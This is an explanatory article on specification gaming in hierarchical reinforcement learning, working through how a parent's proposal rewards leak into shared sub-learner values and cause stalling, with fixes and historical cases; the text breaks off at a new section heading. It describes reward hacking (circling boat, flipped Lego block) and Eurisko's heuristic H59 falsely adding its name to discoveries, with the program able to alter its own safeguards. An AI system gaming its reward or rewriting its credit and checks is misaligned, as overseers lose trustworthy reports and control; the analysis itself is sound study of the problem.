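# Specification gaming by subgoals in hierarchical reinforcement learning

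## How a goal rewards the learner beneath it

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which one learner pursues a goal by calling on other learners that pursue smaller goals. A warehouse robot delivering a parcel might leave the lifting to a separate learner trained only to lift. The approach is more than thirty years old and still in use, and *HiPER* (2026) applies it to language models that act over many turns. Each lower learner needs a reward to learn from, and the goal above often supplies it. If that goal rewards the learner for suggesting an action, regardless of what the action achieves, the learner can store a high value for the suggestion alone. Any other goal that calls on the same learner then gets the false value too.

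### Rewards and action values

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that acts on an external environment, observes the result and chooses its next action by a rule called its policy. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where a robot's arm and a box are and whether the gripper is open. An action is anything the agent can do in that state, such as closing the gripper. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number.

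The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later reward counting for less. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the hierarchical branch, define the discounted return from time $t$ as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where $R$ is the reward at each step and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes on the next step and as 8.1 if it comes two steps after that.

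The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. If an agent has the right values for the best policy, it only needs to pick the highest-valued action in each state. It does not have them at the start, of course. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins set out in his doctoral thesis of 1989, begins with guesses and corrects one of them after every step:

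$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, $s'$ is the state it has reached, and the max term is the highest value it has stored for any action $a'$ in that state. The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the stored value moves toward the new estimate. Suppose the stored value of closing the gripper is 4. The agent closes it and receives no reward, but the best action in the next state has a stored value of 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the new estimate is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, which is 5 above the stored value. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the stored value rises by half that gap, from 4 to 6.5.

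The rule has a single reward term, $r$, and does not record where $r$ came from. It also passes value backwards from $s'$ to $s$, so an error in one state's estimate spreads to the states that lead to it.

### Parent goals and subgoals

A delivery can take hundreds of motor commands, with a reward only at the end. An agent that treats every command as a separate decision has little chance of stumbling on the whole sequence, and if it succeeds, it struggles to tell which commands mattered. Klissarov and colleagues argue that a hierarchy helps with both problems. The agent can aim at nearer milestones while it explores, and it can assign credit among a few large decisions instead of hundreds of small ones.

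A parent goal has its own learner and calls on subgoals. A subgoal is an intermediate condition with its own test of success, and a sub-learner chooses the actions for it and stores their values. For example, the subgoal "the robot holds the box" is met when the gripper has closed on the box and the box hangs clear of the floor. Several parent goals can share this subgoal, because the robot must hold the box before it can load it into a van, weigh it or clear it from a doorway. The same step can be an action at one level and a goal at the level below. In the online essay *Hierarchical planning*, going to the store is an action in a shopper's plan to get groceries and the goal of a finer plan that includes putting on shoes.

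Klissarov and colleagues use the *option* to describe how control passes between levels. An option consists of a set of states in which it may start, a policy that chooses actions while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. Under call-and-return, the simplest arrangement, the parent picks an option, and the sub-learner issues motor commands until the stopping rule applies. The parent then picks again based on the new state. For the parent, the whole lift is a single action, whose reward is the discounted sum of the environment's rewards during it.

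Designs differ in how control returns to the higher level. In *MGHRL* (2019), a two-level system for simulated robots, the lower level returns control when the gripper reaches the subgoal or after a fixed number of attempts. Deeper hierarchies also need a record of which subroutine called which. The agent in *Hierarchical RL with Unlimited Recursive Subroutine Calls* keeps this record by pushing its current subgoal onto a stack each time it calls a new subroutine.

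A hierarchy can also do harm, because a fixed set of options may exclude the best policy, which single actions can always express. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors, which may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle.

### Three rewards that look alike

The environment gives reward for the overall task, which here is getting the parcel to the van. This is the reward the designer ultimately cares about, and in most two-level systems it goes to the upper level. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, describes the usual arrangement, in which the upper level gets positive feedback if the goal it chose helps to complete the task, and the lower level gets feedback for reaching that goal.

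The reward for meeting a subgoal's test is separate from the reward for the overall task. In *MGHRL*, the lower level receives 0 when the gripper comes close enough to the subgoal and −1 otherwise, regardless of how the overall task turns out. Klissarov and colleagues note that this signal is internal to the agent and goes by several names. One is pseudo-reward, the term Thomas Dietterich used in his work on MAXQ, a method that stores a subtask's values separately from those of its parents.

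The third signal is a proposal reward (not a standard term), which a parent gives because the sub-learner proposed an action, or because the parent accepted it, whatever the action then achieves. A proposal is an action or plan that a learner puts forward and that another part of the system accepts or rejects. In his thesis on choosing among competing learners, Mark Humphrys describes agents of this sort. Each one suggests its own action or learns to suggest another agent's, and a separate selection step determines which suggestion the body carries out.

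It is easy to take a proposal reward for a subgoal reward, because the parent can be the one that pays either. In *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced a system called HIRO, the upper controller itself hands the lower one its reward. But it computes that reward with a fixed formula from the goal, the action and the states before and after, so the payment still depends on what happened. The difference lies in what the payment is for. The robot and its box show how the three signals come apart, on the assumption that the parent pays whenever it accepts a grip:

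| What happens | Environment reward | Subgoal reward | Proposal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent accepts a grip, the robot lifts the box, and the box reaches the van | yes | yes | yes |
| The parent accepts a grip and the robot lifts the box, but the van has left | no | yes | yes |
| The parent accepts a grip by the loose flap, and the box never leaves the floor | no | no | yes |

Marvin Minsky discussed a case like the missed van in *Local Responsibility*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). A manager tells a salesman, Charles, to sell more radios. Charles wins a large and profitable order, but radios are in short supply, and the firm is disgraced when it cannot deliver. Minsky asked whether Charles should be rewarded, and called the two ways of deciding "local reward" and "global reward". There is a real argument for rewarding Charles, since he did sell the radios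 and checking the stock was his manager's job. That argument does not apply to the grip by the flap, which failed at the sub-learner's only task.

Designers often add reward signals together, so the update rule receives only their sum, $r$. According to *Hieros* (2023), a common way to push the lower level towards its subgoal is to add a subgoal reward to the environment's own. In *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Manenti and Iannelli (2025) tested a mixed reward on a two-level agent trained to reach a green tile in a small grid of rooms. The upper level chose tiles as goals and earned reward when the agent stepped onto the green one, while the lower level earned reward for reaching the tile set for it. The agent learned faster when the lower level also received a share of the upper level's reward. However, the test used a single goal, so it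 doesn't show how a mixed reward affects a lower level that must later work under a different upper level.

### Why designers reuse a sub-learner

Klissarov and colleagues use the term modularity to mean that a learner can reuse the solution to a subtask without concern for how it was solved. They compare this to a software library, whose users call a function without reading its code. For example, a robot that has learned to hold a box in order to load vans should not have to learn to hold it again in order to weigh a box. Reusing solutions reduces the data needed for each new task and speeds up learning.

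Manenti and Iannelli also tested this. They took the agent that had learned to reach the green tile, moved the tile to a different room, and retrained it, letting the upper level explore while the lower level kept to the actions it already rated best. They recognised that the lower level might have learned a general skill at reaching tiles or a bias towards the old goal. The general skill outweighed any bias. The retrained agent settled after about 6,816 episodes, roughly 21 per cent fewer than the 8,620 or so needed by an agent that started from nothing, and it reached a better reward. However, if the 5,000 episodes of training on the first goal are included, the retrained agent needed more experience in total, so reuse is worthwhile here only if the first task was worth learning anyway or if many more tasks follow. Klissarov and colleagues similarly say that working out the structure of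 a hierarchy can take more effort than solving one problem directly, and that an agent makes up for this by using its subtasks repeatedly.

Minsky had a simpler reason for reuse, based on a machine he built. In *Reinforcement and Reward*, another section of *The Society of Mind*, he describes the Snarc, a set of forty simple agents wired together more or less at random. After each success, a reward made every agent more likely to activate the same neighbours again. The Snarc quickly learned to solve easy problems but never learned to solve hard ones. Minsky concluded that any machine of limited size has to use its agents in different ways in different contexts, and that his reward scheme hindered this. In a complicated maze, an agent might suggest a good direction at one moment and a bad one at the next, and the later reward strengthened both suggestions.

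Reuse has proved difficult for other reasons as well. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reusing abstract actions in other tasks as a long-standing dream of the field, and reports that most approaches did not achieve this because they described states in terms that fitted only one task. A false value would be a different obstacle, because it could lead a new parent to choose badly even if the sub-learner's state descriptions fitted the new task. Guarding against this would require information about which parents had rewarded the sub-learner before and for what, which modularity is supposed to make unnecessary.

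### Specification gaming inside one system

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies an objective as literally written but does not achieve the outcome its designer intended. In one example, the designers wanted an agent playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners to finish the race as quickly as possible. To help it do so, they gave it some reward for hitting green blocks beside the course. The agent learned to circle, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

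Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the reward, not the learning algorithm. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that although the trainers dislike the solution, they have communicated only approval to the model, since training strengthens whatever earned the reward. Similarly, when a sub-learner assigns a high value to a bad grip because a parent rewarded it, the update rule has worked correctly on the reward it received.

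Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give an exact condition for when two rewards can come apart like this. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under one reward function and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected return under another. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

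so that a switch from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like a gain on the first measure and is a loss on the second. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about attic, bedroom and kitchen but rewards it only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then earns 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 and is worth 2. For a sub-learner, $J_1$ would include its proposal rewards and $J_2$ would count only the subgoal's test.

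Skalse and colleagues also prove that if the agent may follow any policy, including random ones, the condition fails to hold for two reward functions only when they rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. A proposal reward that changes the sub-learner's ranking of policies can therefore be gamed in principle, unless the designer restricts the policies. The proof does not establish how often a learner would find a way to game it, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative.

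People wrote the faulty reward in the boat race, but in a hierarchy one part of the system sets the reward for another. The parent that sets it may still be learning which proposals to reward. When a parent goal rewards a sub-learner for its proposals, how does that reward get into the values that other parents use? Which designs keep it out, and what tradeoffs do they make?

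## A subgoal learner paid for its proposals

A proposal reward reaches other parents through the ordinary update rule. A hypothetical robot with two ways of gripping a box illustrates how. Its probabilities and rewards are round numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

### Two grips and two parents

The subgoal is "box in gripper". The subtask starts with the box on the floor and the gripper empty, and the sub-learner can choose between two actions. Action *a* grips the box from above and succeeds with probability 0.9. Action *b* pushes the box to the wall and then grips it, and succeeds with probability 0.2 because the wall leaves little room for the gripper's fingers. A successful grip earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, so by the subgoal's own test, the true utility of *a* is 0.9 and that of *b* is 0.2.

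Either action ends the subtask, whether or not the grip succeeds. There is no next state to pass value back, so the Q-learning update for *b* shortens to

$$Q(b) \leftarrow Q(b) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q(b)\,]$$

and the stored value becomes a running average of the rewards that followed *b*, with recent ones counting for more.

Two parent goals call this sub-learner. P1, "clear the floor", adds 1 to the sub-learner's reward whenever it proposes *b*, while P2, "load the shelf", adds nothing. The sub-learner keeps one value for each action and does not record which parent called it.

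Suppose the stored value of *b* starts out correct, at 0.2, and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.5. P1 calls the sub-learner, which tries *b*, and the grip fails. The sub-learner gets a reward of 0 from the subgoal and 1 from P1, so $r = 1$ and the stored value rises to 0.6. After three more failed grips under P1, it rises to 0.8, 0.9 and then 0.95. The sub-learner now rates *b* above *a*, even though it failed to grip the box in all four attempts.

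With so large a step size, the value swings about, and one failed grip under P2 would halve it. With smaller steps it settles near the average reward. Let $p$ be the share of *b*'s updates that happen under P1. The average reward for *b* is then

$$p\,(0.2 + 1) + (1 - p)\,(0.2) = 0.2 + p$$

and the expected stored value approaches this figure from any starting point, since each update shrinks the remaining gap by a factor of $1-\alpha$. Once $p$ exceeds 0.7, the stored value of *b* exceeds 0.9 and the sub-learner chooses *b* for both parents.

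| Share of *b*'s updates under P1 | Stored value of *a* | Stored value of *b* | Preferred action | How often P2 gets the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | *a* | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | *a* | 90% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | tie | depends on the tie-break |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.95 | *b* | 20% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | *b* | 20% |

P2's success rate stays at 90 per cent while the stored value of *b* climbs from 0.2 to 0.9, then falls to 20 per cent with little warning once the value passes that point. In practice, the change is somewhat less sharp because the stored value varies by chance. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$, it varies around 0.7 with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so it occasionally passes 0.9.

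The sub-learner has to try *b* occasionally to learn about it, even while it rates *a* higher. If its input doesn't identify the calling parent, it tries *b* at the same rate under both parents, and $p$ is P1's share of the calls. For a robot that clears floors three times as often as it loads shelves, $p = 0.75$, and the floor-clearing parent determines how the robot grips in both tasks. P1 needs a smaller share if it gives a larger reward. If P1 gives a reward of $B$ for each proposal of *b*, the sub-learner switches to *b* when $pB$ exceeds 0.7, so at $B = 10$, P1 needs just over 7 per cent of the updates.

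P2 might be able to refuse *b*. If the sub-learner makes no update after a refusal, only P1's calls update *b*'s stored value, which rises to 1.2. P2 avoids the bad grip, but the sub-learner keeps proposing it. If a refusal counts as a reward of 0, the average reward for *b* becomes $1.2p$, and the threshold rises only from 0.7 to 0.75.

The timing of the calls matters too. If P1 makes all the calls for a long time and P2 then makes all of them, a sub-learner with $\alpha = 0.1$ corrects the fault almost at once, because four tries of *b* under P2 bring its expected value from 1.2 to below 0.9. A sub-learner that weights all past rewards equally recovers much more slowly. After 700 tries of *b* under P1, it needs more than 300 under P2, and during those 300 tries P2 loses about 210 boxes that a grip from above would have lifted. If the designer freezes the stored values before P2 arrives,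 the sub-learner never recovers.

### A parent with good reason to pay

P1's reward may be sensible. Suppose a cleaning machine has to cross the floor. A box against the wall is out of its way even if the grip later fails, but a robot holding a box in the middle of the floor is still an obstacle. If the push always works, *b* clears the floor every time, so an extra 1 is a fair measure of what P1 gains from it, and *b* is worth 1.2 to P1 while *a* is worth only 0.9.

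None of this helps P2. The stored value of *b* converges to $0.2 + p$ whether or not P1's payment is wise, and above the threshold P2 gets the box 20 per cent of the time either way.

If P1 makes three quarters of the calls and its payment reflects a real benefit, choosing *b* every time is the best policy for a sub-learner that has to treat all callers alike. It earns 0.95 per call on average, compared with 0.9 for choosing *a* every time. A sub-learner that could distinguish between callers could choose *b* for P1 and *a* for P2, and would earn an average of $0.75 \times 1.2 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 1.125$ per call. Treating all callers alike can also harm P1. If P1 makes only half the calls, the sub-learner grips from above every time, and P1 loses a push it would have benefited from.

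P2 mistakenly uses 0.95 as the value of *b* for getting a box into the gripper. That number mixes *b*'s chance of success with one parent's separate reward for a clear floor. This is value contamination, in which reward meant for one part of the hierarchy enters a value that another part relies on.

Skalse and colleagues' condition for a hackable pair of rewards gives the same threshold. When $p$ is above 0.7, switching from *a* to *b* raises the sub-learner's average return with proposal rewards included, but lowers its return on the subgoal's test from 0.9 to 0.2. Below 0.7, the two measures rank every policy the same way, including policies that choose between *a* and *b* at random, so the pair is not hackable. Whether the sub-learner can game its reward therefore depends on how often each parent calls it. The designer of P1's reward may not know these frequencies, and they can change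 years later when someone adds or retires a parent.

Some current methods derive rewards from a parent's own estimates. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies* (2025) presents a method for teams of agents in which higher levels set goals for lower ones, and agents on the same level exchange messages with their neighbours. The method trains the lower-level policies to maximise an advantage function associated with the upper level. An action's advantage is its value minus the average value of the actions the policy might have taken in the same state. One might hope that subtracting the average also removes a parent's bias.

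It would not do so for the box. Suppose each parent takes its average over an even mix of the two grips. That average is 1.05 under P1 and 0.55 under P2. Action *b* then has an advantage of 0.15 under P1 and −0.35 under P2, while *a* has −0.15 and 0.35. If P1 makes up a proportion $p$ of the mix, the advantage of *b* is $-0.35 + 0.5p$ and that of *a* is $0.35 - 0.5p$. These are equal at $p = 0.7$, as before, because subtracting the average lowers the values of both actions by the same amount and doesn't change their order. This is not evidence of a fault in the message-passing method itself. Lower-level policies trained with it would mislead another parent only if a second upper level, with other uses for the same actions, relied on their values.

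### Paying for every proposal

A designer might try to be fair by having P1 give a reward of 1 for either action. If only P1 calls, the stored values of *a* and *b* tend to 1.9 and 1.2. If both parents call, and the sub-learner tries the two actions equally often under each, the values tend to $0.9 + p$ and $0.2 + p$. The gap is 0.7 in every case, so the robot grips from above, and anyone who checks only its choice of grip will find nothing wrong.

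The problem arises one level up, in designs where a parent compares subgoals by their stored values. In Dietterich's MAXQ, for example, a subtask's own value is part of what the parent expects to gain by calling it, although MAXQ keeps pseudo-rewards out of that value. Suppose the robot could also move the box by hitching up the trolley the box stands on, a subgoal that always succeeds and is worth 1.0. The parent should choose the trolley, because "box in gripper" has a true value of 0.9, but it chooses the gripper because the stored value is 1.9.

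The parent goes wrong at a much smaller share than the sub-learner did when P1 rewarded *b* alone. The gripper's stored value, $0.9 + p$, passes the trolley's 1.0 as soon as $p$ exceeds 0.1, a seventh of the share at which the robot changed its grip. Each wrong choice loses only 0.1 in this example, but a gripper with a stored value of 1.9 would also beat a rival worth 1.8, and that choice would lose 0.9 every time.

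Adding the same constant to every action's value doesn't affect which action is chosen. It causes problems when another part of the system uses the total as a forecast and compares it with the values of a rival sub-learner, which don't include that constant.

### Proposing without acting

Equal rewards for proposals preserve the ranking of the two grips only because both grips end the subtask. Suppose the sub-learner can propose a grip and then withdraw it, which leaves the box where it was and the subtask unfinished. P1 gives a reward of 0.2 for each proposal, even a withdrawn one, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

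The value of withdrawing follows from the Bellman optimality equation, which The Gradient's *The Promise of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* gives as

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Here $Q^*$ is the value of an action if the learner chooses as well as possible afterwards, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. Gripping from above has no next state, so it is worth $0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1$. Withdrawing leads back to the same state. Its value, $x$, must satisfy

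$$x = 0.2 + 0.9\,\max(x,\ 1.1)$$

If $x$ were below 1.1, the right-hand side would equal 1.19, a contradiction. So $x = 0.2 + 0.9x$, which gives $x = 2.0$. Proposing forever without touching the box is therefore worth 2.0, compared with 1.1 for finishing at once with the better grip.

Compromising by withdrawing $k$ proposals and then gripping from above doesn't help. This is worth $2 - 0.9^{\,k+1}$, which is 1.1 with no delay, 1.19 after one withdrawal and 1.27 after two. Every further delay adds a little more, so it is never best to stop withdrawing.

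The sub-learner can learn this by Q-learning in a few steps. Suppose it has already stored 1.1 for gripping from above and 0 for withdrawing, with $\alpha = 0.5$. The first withdrawal earns 0.2 and leads back to a state whose best stored value is 1.1, so the new estimate is 1.19 and the stored value of withdrawing rises to 0.595. After four withdrawals it is about 1.12, just above the value for gripping. From then on, withdrawing has the highest stored value in the next state, so each withdrawal raises the estimate for the next one and the value climbs towards 2.0.

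The payment does not have to be large. With a payment of $c$ for each proposal, stalling forever beats gripping at once whenever

$$c > \frac{0.9\,(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}$$

The threshold is 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 0.009 at $\gamma = 0.99$, which is less than a hundredth of the reward for a successful grip. Designers raise the discount factor to make a learner give more weight to distant rewards, but here doing so also makes a tiny proposal reward worth collecting indefinitely.

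A limit on attempts, like the one in *MGHRL*, caps the loss. If the parent takes back control after ten proposals, a sub-learner that withdraws all ten earns about 1.30, which is still more than 1.1, and the robot never lifts the box. If the sub-learner can track how many proposals remain, it earns more, about 1.65, by withdrawing nine and gripping on the tenth, and the robot lifts the box nine steps late.

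OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* reports a similar case that OpenAI observed itself, the circling boat in Coast Runners, though that agent had no hierarchy. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback on whole episodes might have prevented the circling. Such feedback would probably work for a stalling sub-learner too, since anyone watching would see that the robot never closes its gripper. It is less promising when P1 rewards *b* alone, because every episode under P1 ends with the box against the wall, where P1 requires it. A human evaluator would have to watch P2 to see the problem.

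OpenAI also suggested training on many similar games so that the agent could infer a common-sense aim, such as finishing the race, but cautioned that such methods may have their own shortcomings. A variety of parents would help the sub-learner in a cruder way. If ten parents call equally often and only P1 gives extra reward for *b*, the stored value of *b* tends to 0.3, well below 0.9.

### What the failure needs

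P2 loses its boxes because P1's payment depends on the proposal rather than the result, the payment enters the stored value of *b*, and P2 relies on that value. Removing any one of these conditions protects P2, though this depends on what counts as a result.

If P1 gave its extra 1 only when *b* got the box into the gripper, the stored value of *b* would tend to $0.2 + 0.2p$, which never exceeds 0.4, and the sub-learner would grip from above at every value of $p$. If P1 instead rewarded a different result, finding the box against the wall, the stored value of *b* would still tend to $0.2 + p$, and P2 would do just as badly as before. Rewarding the box's position would end the stalling, since a withdrawn proposal doesn't move the box, but it would protect P2 only if P2 had the same use for a box against the wall. Designs that reward a subtask for the state it leaves behind therefore have to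 handle parents that value the same state differently.

Rewards for results can also be gamed. The Google DeepMind (2020) post that published Krakovna and colleagues' definition describes an agent that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent turned the block over instead. The agent gamed this reward even though it depended on where the block was, not on what the agent had proposed, and there was no second goal to inherit a false value.

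P1 could also keep the payment out of the stored value by keeping its own estimate of what a push is worth and adding it when it chooses, which would leave the stored value of *b* at 0.2. Feudal learning's rule of reward hiding and MAXQ's double bookkeeping both restrict which rewards affect which values. If P1 is the only parent, a stored value of 1.2 for *b* is harmless in this respect, because no other parent relies on it. Stalling would still be a problem, because it needs only one parent.

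*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017) describes a related gap between a proposal and its result. The upper level proposes subgoals, and the levels below try to reach them. In the hindsight part of the upper level's training, if the lower level misses a subgoal, the method records the attempt as though the upper level had proposed the state that the lower level reached. The upper level thus learns as if the levels below never missed. As the paper points out, this gives it no incentive to propose paths that those levels can follow with their current skills, and encourages it to propose the shortest path found so far. The upper level isn't rewarded for the proposal itself, but as with *b*, a proposal can have a high value that its execution does not justify.

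The paper's remedy is to test some of the proposed subgoals and penalise the upper level when the lower level fails to reach one. In its example, the upper level receives −5 for each such failure, and the discount is set to 0 so that later rewards cannot reduce the penalty.

A similar penalty would protect P2 up to a point. If a failed grip is penalized by $m$, then *a* is worth $0.9 - 0.1m$ and the stored value of *b* tends to $0.2 - 0.8m + p$. The sub-learner chooses *b* only if $p$ exceeds $0.7(1 + m)$, and once $m$ passes about 0.43, no share of the calls is large enough. This threshold assumes a payment of 1. A larger payment from P1 requires a larger penalty, so whoever sets the penalty needs to know the largest payment that any parent will ever make. The penalty also makes gripping less attractive than stalling, because a withdrawn proposal never counts as a failed grip, so running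 out of attempts has to count as a failure too.

### Separate values for each parent

The obvious fix is to give each parent its own set of stored values. The sub-learner records which parent called it, and consults and updates only that parent's values. Under P1 the value of *a* tends to 0.9 and that of *b* to 1.2, so the robot pushes the box to the wall. Under P2 the values tend to 0.9 and 0.2, so it grips the box from above. Each parent gets the action that suits it, whatever share of the calls it makes. The robot therefore earns 1.125 per call, which it could not do when the sub-learner had no record of its caller.

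With separate values, P2 no longer learns anything from P1's calls, although most of what those calls reveal would be useful to it. A grip from above succeeds with probability 0.9 whichever parent calls for it, but each parent has to learn this separately. If learning to grip well takes 1,000 attempts, ten parents need 10,000 between them. The parents that call least often take longest to get a competent grip, and they would have gained most from sharing. Separate values would lose savings like the one that Manenti and Iannelli measured.

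Designers can recover some of the loss by starting a new parent with a copy of an existing parent's values, but if P2 starts with P1's, it inherits 1.2 for *b* and has to unlearn it. They can also train a single neural network that receives the parent's identity as an input, so that calls from every parent contribute to the same skill. The network can learn different values for P1 and P2, but both depend on many of the same weights, so an update under P1 can still shift the estimates for P2. The size of that shift would depend on the network and the training data, and can't be calculated from the box example.

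Keeping separate values for each parent stops one parent's rewards from distorting another's values, but it doesn't correct distortions caused by a parent's own rewards. If P1 gives a reward of 0.2 for every proposal, the values under P1 are still 2.0 for endless proposing and 1.1 for finishing, so the sub-learner stalls whenever P1 calls it. P2 gets its boxes, but P1 never gets a clear floor. Likewise, if P1 gives a reward of 1 for either grip and then compares subgoals using its own records, the gripper's value of 1.9 leads it to pass over the better trolley.

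Both parents' figures contain the same 0.9 and 0.2, and they differ only by the extra 1 that P1 gives for *b*. A designer could therefore share the part that measures the subgoal's own test and store only the extra reward separately, which is close to the double bookkeeping in MAXQ.

### The search for a real case

No confirmed first-hand report of this failure has turned up, so the box robot remains a constructed example. Krakovna asked readers to submit more cases in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post presenting her master list, but none of the readers who commented there described a sub-learner that came to value its own proposals.

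That is weak evidence that the failure never happens. Krakovna's post reserves the term for behaviour that is clearly a hack and excludes solutions that are merely suboptimal. From P2's side, the box failure looks merely suboptimal. An engineer would see a gripping skill that worked in one job but does badly in another, and would probably blame poor transfer or too little training. To recognise the behaviour as gaming, the engineer would have to look at the stored values and P1's payments, and few people would have a reason to do that.

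The failure may also be rare for a less worrying reason. In many two-level systems, including HIRO and MGHRL, the lower level's reward depends on the state it reaches, so a proposal alone earns no reward. Experiments also often use a single overall goal, so there is no second parent to harm.

The stored values would sometimes reveal the fault. A grip can earn at most 1 on the subgoal's own test, so a settled value above 1 must include something else. In the box example, this happens when $p$ exceeds 0.8. When $p$ is between 0.7 and 0.8, the stored value of *b* is between 0.9 and 1.0, which is high enough to change the robot's choice but still plausible as a success rate. Comparing that value with the number of boxes lifted would reveal the fault.

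A simple simulation could test the account. Two parents would share one sub-learner that picks an action at random on a tenth of its calls, and the experimenter would raise P1's share of the calls in steps. P2's success rate should stay near 86.5 per cent, slightly below 90 because of the random choices, until P1's share passes 0.7, and then fall to about 23.5 per cent. In a control run with separate values for each parent, it should stay near 86.5 per cent throughout. A harder test would use a neural network and a skill that takes thousands of steps to learn, where the size of the leak is unknown.

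## Rules that earn credit by bidding or by claiming others' results

The closest documented case to the box robot's failure predates Q-learning. In the 1980s and 1990s, several researchers built systems from many small components that proposed actions and earned credit, and they had to decide what the credit should be for. One researcher found a component that had reached almost the maximum score without discovering anything.

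### Eurisko and heuristic H59

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko searched for new concepts and new heuristics, which are rules of thumb that guide a search. One heuristic suggested trying to generalise any operator that had worked many times. As Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983), the program kept a record for each concept and heuristic, with a slot called Worth that held a number from 0 to 1000.

Eurisko changed these numbers with experience. When it designed fleets for the war game Traveller, its record for energy guns started with a Worth of 500. Simulated battles showed that a ship with enough armour was immune to them, and Eurisko gradually lowered the figure to 100. A separate slot, MyWorth, scored how useful the record had been to Eurisko itself. For energy guns, MyWorth fell from 500 to 400 after Eurisko had spent time comparing them with other weapons and learned little.

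When several heuristics could help with a task, Eurisko preferred those with higher Worth, other things being equal. Each record also had a slot for its creator's name. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, all these slots held Lenat's name at first, but more and more of them came to hold the names of heuristics.

H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote for itself, and its Worth quickly rose to 999. Lenat could not see why, so he monitored it. Whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

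This kind of cheating was hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules could change any of the program's code, including any safeguards. Lenat eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

H59 resembles action *b* in the box example in two ways. Its credit had nothing to do with what it achieved, and the credit went into a stored number that the whole program used when it chose among heuristics. But nobody had decided to reward H59. It got its credit by writing to the record of discoverers, whereas P1 rewards *b* because its designer set it up that way. Protected code stops a rule from editing the record, but it would not help P2, since the robot's sub-learner never alters P1's reward. Lenat's account of H59 also mentions no task that went worse, so the case shows a false value in a shared store but not a second parent that did worse because of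 it.

Lenat was happy for Eurisko to exploit rules elsewhere. In Traveller, a hit on the crew cut their number to the next power of ten below, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, and the fleets won in both 1981 and 1982. He checked the runs about every twelve hours of machine time, removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. H59 attracted attention because its score was so high, and a similar rule with a Worth of 600 might have lasted much longer.

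### The bucket brigade

John Holland's classifier systems also gave each rule a score, but a rule had to give up part of that score to act. A classifier is a rule with a condition, which matches certain messages from sensors or other rules, and an action, which posts a new message. In *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, Holland (1985) wanted to reward rules that act early and help make a later success possible.

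Each rule has a strength $s$. When messages satisfy its condition, it makes a bid

$$b = c\,r\,s$$

where $r$ measures how specific the condition is and $c$ is a small constant such as 1/8. Only the highest bidders become active. The payments then work as follows:

1. Each winning rule subtracts its bid from its own strength.
2. The rules whose messages satisfied the winner's condition receive that bid in equal shares.
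3. The winner posts its message. If another rule uses the message and wins on the next step, the first rule receives that rule's bid.
4. If the environment gives a reward, every rule active at that moment receives an equal share of it.

Suppose the box robot has three such rules. Rule A moves the arm over the box, B closes the gripper, and C lifts. Each starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of that strength, and the environment gives a reward of 20 when the box leaves the floor. A responds only to the camera, so no other rule receives its bid.

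On the first run, A pays 10 and falls to 90. B then pays A 10, which brings A back to 100, and C pays B 10, which brings B back to 100. C falls to 90, then goes up to 110 when the box rises and C receives the reward. On the second run, C bids 11, so B makes a profit of 1. A makes its first profit on the third run.

| After run | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
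| 1 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| 2 | 100 | 101 | 119 |
| 3 | 100.1 | 102.8 | 127.1 |
| Many | 200 | 200 | 200 |

All three strengths settle at 200, where each bid is 20 and every rule gives away as much strength as it receives. No rule needs a record of the whole sequence, because each transfer involves only neighbours in the chain. However, learning is slow because credit moves back only one rule per run, so a rule that acts $n$ steps before the reward gets credit only after about $n$ runs.

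### How an idle rule gets paid

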